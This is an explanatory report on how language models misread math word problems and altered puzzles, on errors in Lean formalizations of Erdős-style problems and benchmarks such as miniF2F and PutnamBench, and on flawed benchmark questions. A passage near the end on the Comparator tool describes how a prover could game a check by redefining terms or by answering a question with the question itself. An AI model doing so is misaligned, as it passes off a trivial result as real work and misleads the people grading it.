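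School word problems are closer to mathematics. In one classic problem, Steve has four planks of 2.5 meters, and the task is to work out how many 1-meter planks he can get from them. Each plank yields two and a useless half-meter offcut, so the answer is 8, not the 10 found by dividing the total length. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and marked the answers by hand. On problems like the one about planks, GPT-3.5 Turbo took the real situation into account 47% of the time and o3 85% of the time. On problems that made no sense, such as deducing a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board, o3 calculated an answer 29% of the time. GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on a collection of classic problems of both kinds, with 80% of its answers acceptable.

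Strohmaier and colleagues attribute these errors partly to training. They reviewed 213 studies and found that the most popular collections of word problems consist almost entirely of ones a solver can answer without thinking about the situation. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by retraining a model. Their title is also harsher than their figures, since o3 often made sense of the plank problem.

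Sometimes a model notices that a problem lacks necessary information and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models which did well on complete problems declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. They then trained a Qwen3 model on incomplete problems. After training, the model recognized in its written reasoning that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, but declined to answer in only 63.6%. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that in about a fifth of the cases where reasoning models failed to ask for information, they had recognized the need to ask.

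### Familiar puzzles with altered wording

Models also make the opposite error, adding conditions that the author did not intend or answering a better-known problem instead of the one given. Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, found both kinds of error when they gave 50 high-school-level problems to eight models. In one problem, a runner at the edge of a swimming pool tries to beat a swimmer to a point on the other side, and o1-preview suggested that the runner should run through the pool. Each model answered each problem once, and Boye marked all 400 answers by hand. The best model, o3-mini, solved 40 of the 50 problems.

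Six of the eight models made the opposite mistake on another problem. Set A has n numbers and set B has n + 1 different ones. The task is to build a sequence of 2n + 1 numbers that alternates between the sets and starts and ends with a number from A. Such a sequence needs n + 1 entries from A, one more than A contains. The problem doesn't forbid repeats, so alternating one number from A with one from B is enough. The six models failed because they assumed that each number could appear only once.

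Boye and Moëll call that assumption unwarranted and suspect the models had seen a similar problem in training. The assumption may be more reasonable than they allow, because the sizes n and n + 1 look as if someone chose them to leave the solver exactly one number short. A human reader could well infer from this that repeats were not allowed.

Altered puzzles give cleaner evidence, because a wrong answer can be traced to the original problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 simple problems in Chinese and changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. One original asks when two cars 300 kilometers apart will meet if they drive toward each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% and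 23%.

A model might reasonably take an altered condition for a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 41%. Across all the models, however, the average shortfall from the original scores shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so attempts to correct typing errors explain at most a small part of the failure. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%, and it made some models so strict that they would not say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

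Later work found the same pattern. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. But some published failure rates exaggerate the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed the people simplifying famous puzzles to check that large models still gave the old answer, which favors puzzles that fool models. These studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

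*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes an altered version of Fibonacci's puzzle, in which the task is to count the rabbits descended from one pair if every pair keeps breeding. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the usual Fibonacci answer.

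### Does one explanation cover both errors?

*BrainBench* attributes such errors to models falling back on the answer that usually goes with similar wording. This explains many of them, including those on the car wash problem and the altered puzzles. Models suggest walking to the car wash because short distances usually mean walking, and they answer the famous version of an altered puzzle because the wording usually belongs to that version.

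Repeating stock answers does not explain the errors on the Erdős problems well. An agent that proves the literal reading of an obscure problem has no stock answer to repeat and has to follow the wording closely, which models failed to do with the altered puzzles. The two errors probably have different causes, and which one occurs may depend on how well known the problem is. A model given the Erdős–Straus conjecture without the word "positive" may well recognize it and supply the word from memory, but it could not do this for an obscure problem. Researchers could test this by removing the same kind of condition from famous and obscure problems and comparing the results.

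In all of these errors, the model makes too little use of clues about what the author wants. The reasoning model that rejected the rabbit puzzle as trivial reasoned as a careful expert would about a suspiciously easy Erdős problem. That inference is right when the author left out a word by accident, but wrong when the author changed one on purpose. A general instruction to be more or less literal will therefore fix one error at the risk of causing the other, so the model needs information about whether the wording is accidental or deliberate.

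### What to tell the model

The most direct remedy is to write the missing condition or definition into the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing a clause that stated the hidden condition, without giving away the answer, with an irrelevant clause of the same length. Stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models, which had missed fewer conditions, gained at most 7. For a research problem, the equivalent is to copy the source's definitions of its technical terms into the prompt.

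If a model can search the web, naming the source should help it find definitions, partial results and the author's remarks, though none of these experiments measured the benefit. The name of a famous problem may also lead the model to solve the familiar version even if the person posing it has changed something. Showing the model the original can help with this. When Yan and colleagues placed the original problem and its solution before the altered one, scores on the altered problems rose by 5 points on average, and by 13 when they also told the model to take the wording literally.

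Asking the model to state its reading takes little effort, but it may not change the reading. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model made a statistically reliable improvement in telling the paired questions apart, and the gain was 4 points. When GPT-5.4 had to list conditions, it caught no more of the real conditions and applied 5 percentage points more of the absent ones.

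*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving to the car wash in all 100 trials when given a short prompt with a fixed reasoning framework. With the same framework inside the long prompts of a real product, it did so in 0% to 30% of trials. The study tested a single question, without a paired version in which walking is right, so it is weak evidence that the framework improves judgment in general, but it is a good reason to keep the prompt short.

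Stating how the model interpreted the problem mainly helps the person who checks the answer. A line such as "I take x, y and z to be nonzero integers of either sign" lets them spot a mismatch in seconds, before they work through the proof. This line should come before the solution. Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question was answerable before starting on it, and to stop if it was not. After this training, the models almost always declined to answer once they had detected a gap. Prompting a model to follow the same order will probably have less effect than the training did.

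The user should also ask the model to report when the problem looks too easy. No experiment here tested that request, and similar ones have had mixed results. In the study by Tong and colleagues, a model prompted to express its uncertainty scored only 9.58 on the flawed problems, compared with 51.73 for a trained model. An example seems to work better than an instruction alone. For the altered problems that had no solution, Yan and colleagues told the models to read literally and gave them another unsolvable problem as an example. The share of correct answers rose from 13% to 58% for GPT-4.5 and from 14% to 41% for o1, but only from 3% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1. By analogy, it may help to show the model a trivial solution, such as the three-line proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture when the word "positive" is left out, and explain why it does not count.

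The rabbit puzzle suggests one precaution: the model should report its suspicion and not silently repair the problem. For Ben Green's Problem 58, a prompt along these lines would do:

> Let A + B be the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. For all sufficiently large N, must A + B contain a composite number whenever A and B are subsets of {1, ..., N} with at least $N^{0.49}$ elements each? A negative answer needs counterexamples for infinitely many N. This is Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems. Before you start, state how you read each condition. If the wording allows a very short solution, give it and name the condition that seems to be missing. Then work on the version you think the author meant, and label it as such.

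Checking the answer in a fresh session can also help. Aletheia's developers found that a model recognizes flaws it had overlooked when it verifies its solution in a separate step, without its earlier reasoning. The fresh session also needs the source's definitions, or it will approve the same literal reading.

Those conditions have to match the version of the problem that the model received. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses in their sample correctly. When they also told it the hidden condition, it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions from which they had removed that condition.

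## Stating the problem in a formal language

A problem written in Lean has only one reading, so a model cannot choose an easier one. However, whoever writes the Lean statement may misstate the original problem, and Lean's kernel checks only the proof, not whether the statement matches that problem.

Writing a faithful statement is harder than it looks, partly because Lean gives values to expressions that are normally undefined, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). In Lean, 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A statement that divides by zero therefore produces no error message, but it means something its writer did not intend.

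### Where 291 errors came from

*Formal Conjectures* sorted 291 corrected misformalizations from Google DeepMind's collection of research problems by where the error entered. The collection contained 7,559 Lean statements at the time. At the *translation* level, the source is accurate and explicit, but the writer of the Lean version gets it wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the source is accurate but leaves something out. At the *source* level, the original text is not what its author intended.

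| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean version drops or changes something in the source, such as a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 (3%) |
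| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts would supply | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as authors repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

The levels also run roughly from easy to hard to fix, for someone who knows Lean but not the subject. That person can repair a misplaced bracket alone, but has to ask a specialist what an author writing in 1969 had in mind. (The one mathematical error is in Problem 728.)

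### Corrected statements, line by line

In Lean, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which includes 0. The lines below leave out some type labels and simplify some notation.

**A bound that fails at 0.** Choose finitely many elements that generate a group, and count how many elements can be reached by multiplying together at most n of them or their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most $C n^d$ for some constants C and d. The collection's first definition contained the line

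```
∀ n : ℕ, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n ^ d
```

In words, for every natural number n, the count for the generating set S is at most C times n to the power d. The integers under addition should satisfy this definition. At most n steps of size 1 from 0 reach the 2n + 1 integers from −n to n, and 2n + 1 ≤ 3n when n ≥ 1. At n = 0, however, the count is 1 and the bound is 3 × 0 = 0. A larger C still gives a bound of 0, and d = 0 gives a constant bound, which the count exceeds as n grows. The integers and every other infinite group therefore failed the definition. The correction replaces `∀ n : ℕ` with `∀ n > 0`.

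**Coefficients above the degree.** Another definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The original definition required the coefficient of $x^i$ in f to be odd for every natural number i. The polynomial $x^2 + x + 1$ fails this condition, although the coefficients we write are all odd, because in Lean it also has coefficients of $x^3$, $x^4$ and every higher power, all equal to 0, which is even. Every other polynomial fails for the same reason. Any theorem about all such polynomials would therefore have been true simply because there were none, and any claim that one exists would have been false. The corrected line starts `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree`, so the condition applies only to coefficients up to the degree.

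*Formal Conjectures* counts both of these as semantic errors. Problem 944 had a misrepresentation error. The problem is whether there are graphs that need at least four colors and have certain other properties. The Lean version fixed the set V of vertices outside the statement and then wrote `∃ (G : SimpleGraph V)`, so the claim had to hold for every V. It fails when V has only one vertex, because a graph with one vertex needs only one color. The corrected version, `∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V)`, lets the solver choose the vertices too. Problem 1054 had a syntactic error. A bracket closed too late, so Lean took the limiting value of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead of the limiting value of f(n)/n.

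**"Subgraph" and "induced subgraph".** The Lean statement of the induced version of Problem 128 quantifies over sets W of vertices and uses `G.induce W`, which keeps every edge between vertices in W. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the missing word "induced" as an implicit convention, because the problem is trivial without it. It concedes that "reporting error" would also fit, since Erdős's own 1993 paper includes the word. The boundaries between the types are partly a matter of judgment.

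**"Equal to" and "at most".** An internal draft of Problem 918 required this of the graph G:

```
∀ W, #W = ℵ₁ → (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀
```

The formal condition requires that for every set W of ℵ₁ vertices, the subgraph on W has chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. No graph of the required kind can satisfy this, because ℵ₁ of its vertices would share a color and the subgraph on them would need only one. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, found this trivial solution. Commenters on Bloom's site had already found an even easier one for ordinary subgraphs, which is to delete all the edges so that one color is enough. Changing `=` to `≤` restores the question from 1968. It also makes the choice between induced and ordinary subgraphs irrelevant, because deleting edges never increases the number of colors a graph needs.

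**A question that changed.** The attempts to write Problem 978 in Lean added conditions to the English question, which is about values of a polynomial f of degree k that no prime to the power k − 2 divides. One of the conditions, that no such prime power divides every value of f, may look unnecessary once k is more than 3 and not a power of two. The following polynomial of degree 5 shows why it is needed:

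$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.$$

The polynomial f does not factor over the integers. Five consecutive integers include two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides their product and therefore divides f(n). Since k − 2 = 3 and 8 = 2³, f has no value of the kind the question asks about.

### Why unstated conventions are only 8% of the total

Every statement in the collection has to be translated into Lean, and there are many ways to make a mistake in doing so, whereas only some sources leave out a condition that matters. Experts who write Lean also fill in many conventions without noticing. Lean requires a type for every variable, so someone formalizing the Erdős–Straus conjecture has to decide what kind of number x is, and will probably remember then that it should be positive.

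The way errors are classified lowers the figure further. A mathematician who calls a count "bounded by a polynomial" assumes, without saying so, that n = 0 does not matter. That is an unstated convention in this report's terms, but the taxonomy classifies the resulting error as semantic, because the person writing the formal statement forgot that ℕ starts at 0.

These are also counts of errors that somebody noticed and fixed, so they depend on how easy each type is to notice as well as how common it is. A statement with a stray bracket is often absurd, and a prover settles it in minutes, while one that lacks a specialist's convention but is still hard can stay in the collection for years. The total is uncertain too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report 511 merged fixes in the same collection as of 2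 October 2026. The two teams presumably count differently.

An audit that covers every item in a set is a better guide. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed the statements by hand and then had AI models audit all of them. The models found that the team had made mistakes in 11 statements. The reviewers and the models also found slips in the published theorems of nine papers. Nearly all of these slips were missing conditions. For example, Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2, and an inequality by Larry Guth and James Maynard can fail at T = 1. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao did not say that a set had to be nonempty.

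None of these slips undermines the intended theorem, but in several cases a Lean version that copied the published wording would have been false. In this set, omissions in the source were nearly as frequent as the team's remaining mistakes. The comparison makes the team look slightly more accurate than it was, because its manual review had already removed some mistakes before the audit. Still, it suggests that the 8% share understates how often mathematicians leave conditions out.

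### Errors in published benchmarks

miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, is one of the most widely used tests for automated provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the English and Lean versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were impossible to prove as written. Most of the others were provable, and many were easier than the original. For example, one problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the value of f(4, 1981) for a function defined by three rules, but a Lean version asks only for a proof of a formula linking f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y).

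Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on miniF2F and four other benchmarks, including ProofNet, a set of 371 textbook exercises. They checked about 10,000 statements, counting all the versions in circulation, and produced 4,833 findings. Most findings are warnings, for instance that the checker could not establish that a denominator is nonzero. For 398 findings, there is a machine-checked proof that something is wrong. Half of those come from ProverBench, which declared 199 statements as axioms, so that a prover could cite each statement as its own proof. This is a fault in how the benchmark was packaged, not in how the problems were translated. Neither the 4,833 nor the 398 gives an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions.

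One of their examples shows how natural-number subtraction can reverse a claim. Let M be the set of numbers $a^2 + 1$ and N the set of numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where a and b are positive integers. Then M is {2, 5, 10, ...} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...}, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version used natural numbers, for which Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. This makes $b^2 - 4b$ equal 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so $b^2 - 4b + 5$ equals 5 in all three cases. N becomes {5, 10, 17, ...}, which is a proper subset of M.

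Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProofNet exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and they wrongly call the condition essential. The exercise is to find a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only in 0 but has the same image under the map as the whole space. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions by the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, so the Lean version is true and slightly more general than the textbook's.

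Provers have done much of the work of checking the formal statements in PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to solve 670 of them, which they describe as every solvable problem. Another system, presented in *Maestro* (2026), disproved two PutnamBench statements, presumably the two left unsolved in *h1*.

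One of the two concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and for which f(2/3) = 3/2. The task is to show that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean statement ended with `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which refers to f(1)/2 because Lean applies a function before it divides. Here f(1) is the sum of the coefficients. Infinitely many of them must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and cannot equal 3/2. The sum therefore diverges, and Lean assigns it the value 0. Since 0/2 is rational, the Lean statement was false. Writing `f (1/2)` corrects it.

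In the other, five points on a circle were supposed to form a regular pentagon. The Lean version required only that some closed tour of all five points have steps of equal length. An equilateral triangle ABC with two points at A, two at B and one at C also meets this condition, with the tour A, B, A, B, C, so the statement needed to require that the points be distinct.

PutnamBench's near-perfect solve rate means that few if any of its other statements are impossible to prove. The rate doesn't show how many statements are easier than the original problems, because a prover can solve those too. In miniF2F, such statements greatly outnumbered the impossible ones.

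### Expert review and small tests

People who know both Lean and the subject review every addition to the Google DeepMind collection, and they can supply what the text leaves out. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields do not mention that their sets and functions are measurable, and that a "solution" of a differential equation may satisfy it exactly or only in one of several weaker senses. When a paper left such a point unclear, the team wrote to its authors. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that Epoch AI's software had written. Where the source contained several possible questions, as in Problem 138, the benchmark uses the one that seemed closest to the spirit of the source.

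Manual review can miss details that are easy to read past. The 11 mistakes in the *Annals* set all remained after an in-depth manual review that looked specifically for edge cases and missing hypotheses. An expert who knows the theorem recognizes it in Lean just as in English, and does not check the case n = 0.

Test lemmas catch this kind of error. Each is a simple fact, with its proof, that must hold if a definition is right. "The integers have polynomial growth" and "$x^2 + x + 1$ has odd coefficients" would each have exposed one of the faulty definitions above within minutes, because neither can be proved from the definition it tests. The collection contains 2,144 such tests and 608 basic facts about its definitions, which together make up more than a third of its statements. It is best to test both an example that should satisfy the definition and one that should not, because a definition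 that everything satisfies will pass any test of the first kind.

Tests work less well on the final statement than on the definitions it uses. If all the definitions are right but the theorem lacks "for all sufficiently large N", as Green's Problem 58 did, no test of a definition will reveal the omission. A writer who has misunderstood a term may also well write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

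### Letting provers attack the statement

The automated provers that the Google DeepMind project runs on its statements have no information about what a statement is supposed to mean. This helps expose faulty statements, because the provers explore degenerate cases that an expert ignores. When Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 statements marked as open, it settled eight open problems and found short disproofs of several faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

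*Maestro* describes a system that disproved 22 statements across five benchmarks, half of them in a set about verifying software. Some of the errors arose in the formal translation, and others were already in the source. One algebra problem concerned rings that are not division rings, meaning that some nonzero element has no inverse. The Lean version required only that the ring not be a field. Since a field in Lean must also be commutative, the quaternions met this condition even though they are a division ring. Three other algebra statements were faithful to their source, but the source's claim was false. A statement about hypergraphs was already wrong in the research paper it came from. It asserted the existence of k edges with a certain property without ensuring that the hypergraph had k edges, so a hypergraph with seven edges is a counterexample for k = 8.

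Finding these faults is useful even though it settles no conjecture. Moalla and colleagues consider it as important as finding proofs. Most of the faults they reported have since been fixed. The Google DeepMind team passes such corrections on to the original sources, and Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on the website as a result. An evaluation should therefore record a disproof of a faulty statement separately. Counting it as a solved open problem makes the score too high, while counting it as a failure gives the model no credit for finding a fault that several people had overlooked.

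Provers can find only the errors that make a statement easy to prove or easy to disprove. If a missing condition leaves the statement about as hard as before, the prover fails, as it would on the correct version. More than 300 problems in miniF2F needed correction, and trying to disprove each statement could have exposed at most the 16 that were impossible. An easy proof doesn't show that a statement is wrong, because some competition problems are meant to be easy, so somebody still has to compare the proof with the intended question.

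### Comparing the statement with its source

A language model is the natural tool for finding weakened statements because it can compare the Lean statement with the English one and list the differences, but it is not dependable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about six kinds of mismatch on a set of 92 problems with known errors and comparisons. The model detected 91% of the mismatches present, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. It did best on wrong definitions and missing content, and worst on errors in the English problem itself.

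In *Fyan*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 300 Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, half of which experts had labeled faithful. The team rechecked all 300 against a single criterion and relabeled 56 of the 150 "faithful" statements as unfaithful, but none from unfaithful to faithful. Under the new labels, a model that gave a direct verdict caught 64% of the unfaithful statements.

A more structured procedure caught 78%. The model first breaks the English problem into objects, hypotheses and claims before it sees any Lean. It then matches each piece with its counterpart in Lean, and an ordinary program computes the verdict from the worst match. If a hypothesis is missing from the Lean version, its piece has no counterpart. By the original labels, this procedure also raised 39 false alarms, compared with 8 for the direct verdict, though the relabeling suggests some of those alarms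 were right. Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra alarms are worth accepting because a false alarm adds one more round of checking, while a missed error stays in the library and later theorems build on it.

It is unsafe to let a model rewrite a statement until another model approves it. Ospanov and colleagues tested the Kimina autoformalizer, a model that translates problems into Lean, on half of miniF2F. With one attempt per problem, an automatic judge accepted 59% of the translations and human reviewers accepted 88%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge accepted 98% and the reviewers 91%. For another translator, Herald, the judge accepted about 97% after 128 attempts and the reviewers about 66%. Each attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong translation, so even a judge that is too strict on a single attempt becomes too lenient over 128.

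The comparison can also miss unstated conventions. If the source and the Lean statement both say "subgraph", a model that only compares them will approve, whatever the author meant by the word. The models in the *Annals* audit did find missing conditions in published theorems, but Browning and colleagues had also told them to check special cases and to look for a simple proof or disproof. A prompt for this purpose should include both requests, along with the author's definitions and any remarks on partial results.

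When the Lean version of a problem has to differ from the source, the writer can add a second version that follows the source closely and prove in Lean that the first version implies the second. A person then has to check only that the second version is faithful to the source. Such a proof is possible if the first version has weaker assumptions or a stronger conclusion. Zhao and colleagues require one before they accept a substantial change.

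### Keeping the statement fixed

The remaining danger is that a prover changes the problem, either by submitting a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Lean's *Comparator* program guards against this. The person posing the problem writes a trusted file that contains the statement with a placeholder for its proof, and the solver returns a second file with the proof filled in. Comparator accepts the solution only if the statement and every definition it relies on are identical in the two files, the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and the kernel accepts the proof after rechecking everything from scratch. Every submission to *FrontierMath Erdős* has to pass Comparator.

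Comparator treats the trusted file as correct. If that file contains the faulty version of the growth bound, Comparator will require a proof of the faulty version and reject a proof of the right one. Its guarantee therefore depends on how well the statement was reviewed, tested and attacked beforehand.

The guarantee is weaker for problems that require an answer as well as a proof. The trusted file then leaves a gap for the answer, and the solver may be able to fill it with the question itself. In Lean's example, the solver must choose a statement and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The poser expects "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator cannot detect that this doesn't answer the question, so a person or another program has to check.

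Where possible, it is safer to leave no such gap. The Google DeepMind collection now states a yes-or-no question as a claim that the solver must prove or disprove. *FrontierMath Erdős* treats the Hadwiger–Nelson problem similarly. The problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark poses a separate conjecture for each number.

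## Wording and grading benchmark questions

The number of solutions to $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ in whole numbers depends on which of three senses of "whole numbers" is meant. In positive integers there are 2 solutions, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Allowing 0 adds (0, 5) and (5, 0), which makes 4. Allowing negative numbers as well makes 12, because every nonzero number can then have either sign. An answer key based on positive integers lists only 2, so a grader using it would mark 4 and 12 wrong, though both are defensible.

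A model may also match the answer key while reading the question differently. The counts above treat (3, 4) and (4, 3) as two solutions. A model that allows 0 but ignores order finds the pairs {3, 4} and {0, 5}, so it also answers 2 and gets credit. "How many ordered pairs (x, y) of positive integers satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 25$?" avoids both problems.

### Rewording a question to get one answer

Many competition problems ask for a proof, which cannot be graded with an answer key. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the short-answer part, they picked 400 competition problems and reworded some so that each had a clear, nontrivial short answer. Question writers who want such answers usually ask for a single number, avoid yes-or-no questions and specify the units.

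Asking for a number instead of a proof lets a program grade the answers, but the grader no longer checks the reasoning, and Luong and colleagues point out that a short answer is often much easier to guess than to derive. The change can also make a clear problem ambiguous. A proof that $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ has finitely many integer solutions covers all three senses of "whole numbers", but the answer to "how many?" depends on which sense is meant.

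A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so question writers usually ask for the smallest example instead. This can make the answer depend on an unstated convention. For example, some numbers are a sum of two squares in two ways, ignoring order, under every convention. But the smallest such number is 25 if 0 counts as a square (0 + 25 and 9 + 16), 50 if the squares must be positive (1 + 49 and 25 + 25), and 65 if the two squares in each sum must also be different (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Asking for the smallest example also reveals that one exists.

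Specifying units settles whether a right angle should be given as 90 or π/2. This has little downside, though an instruction such as "give the area as a multiple of π" reveals that π appears in the answer.

IMO-Bench allows answers that are not numbers. Its grader is a language model that compares the final answer with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as "all real numbers except −4" for $(-\infty, -4) \cup (-4, \infty)$. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers, rejecting 8 of the 525 they had accepted and accepting 1 of the 275 they had rejected. A grader like this prevents most grading errors caused by differences in format, but it can't correct for a key that assumes the wrong convention, because it grades answers against that key.

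Luong and colleagues also altered the problems so that models could not answer from memory, but such changes can put a condition where readers may miss it. In one problem they replaced positive numbers x, y and z with a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The two versions are equivalent only if flat triangles don't count, since a flat triangle makes one of the three expressions 0. In another altered problem, the solver must determine when the number of solutions is even, and the answer can depend on whether order matters. For example, $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ has 2 solutions in positive integers if (3, 4) and (4, 3) count separately, and 1 otherwise. Neither problem is necessarily faulty, but altered questions need the same checks as new ones. All the models scored lower after the alterations, and an author who sees such a drop should rule out new ambiguities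 before attributing it to memorization.

### Catching ambiguity before publication

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is a set of questions that mathematicians wrote at a workshop. The mathematicians could see how five models answered their drafts, and many then revised the question, and sometimes the answer. Model replies are useful for revision because when a model reads a question differently from its writer, the reasoning shows how.

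The same workshop accepted a question only if at most three of the five models got it right. This rule selects for hard questions, but also for badly worded ones, since an answer key that uses an unexpected convention makes every model look wrong. It was therefore sensible to have the authors review again every question that no model had solved.

Length is another difficulty. Gilbert recounts in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the organizers of First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems, wanted fairly short, self-contained statements. Those aims conflict because authors save space by dropping the conditions a specialist would supply anyway.

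Whether a problem seems self-contained depends on the reader. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a large collection of research-level problems, four doctoral students in mathematics rated whether problems stated their assumptions and were well-posed. They gave the top score in 93.5% of 138 reviews, but they were told to assume the reader was a specialist. A general-purpose model, or a specialist in a neighboring field, might find more gaps.

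### What audits found

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard unpublished problems. The model answers each one by submitting a short program that returns its answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

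Those totals count bad wording and wrong answer keys together. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three faults individually, one in the grader and two in problem statements, all fixed in January 2026. On one of the misstated problems, a public sample called PLD1, several models had correctly answered the question as worded. Three cases are too few to estimate what share of faults come from wording, but they show that some wording faults remained after expert vetting.

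In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models separately check the statement, answer and solution of each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, more than 92% had a valid statement, while 36.8% had a wrong answer. Wrong answers were at least four times as common as faulty or doubtful statements. Among the mathematics statements that needed repair, the most common defect was garbled notation or terminology (40%), ahead of missing information.

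This probably understates the role of wording, for two reasons. Zhai and colleagues counted a statement as valid if the conventions it relied on were explicit or standard in the field, so many statements with unstated conventions passed. An auditor can also often choose whether to blame the question or the answer key. If a question asks for the number of solutions of $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ "in integers" and the key says 2, one auditor will add "positive" to the question and another will change the key to 12.

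In physics, by contrast, only 30% of the questions that did not pass unchanged had a valid statement, and most of the others were uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the same exam, which found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, needs a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses $10^7$, but $10^6$ is equally standard, so a model that chooses $10^6$ loses the point even if its reasoning is sound.

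Older and easier sets had the same faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers several, including GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Its method looks for questions with unusual results, such as those that strong models fail and weak models pass, and sends the 50 most suspicious to a human reviewer. In the best case, 84% of these questions had real flaws: an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key, or a grader that rejected "4.00" because the key had "4". This rate applies only to the suspicious questions, so it does not show how common flaws are in a whole benchmark.

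### Checking programs for open problems

Open problems have no known answers to grade against. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI accepts open problems into its collection only if a computer can verify their solutions, so that nobody has to read AI-generated proofs. This rule suits problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test.

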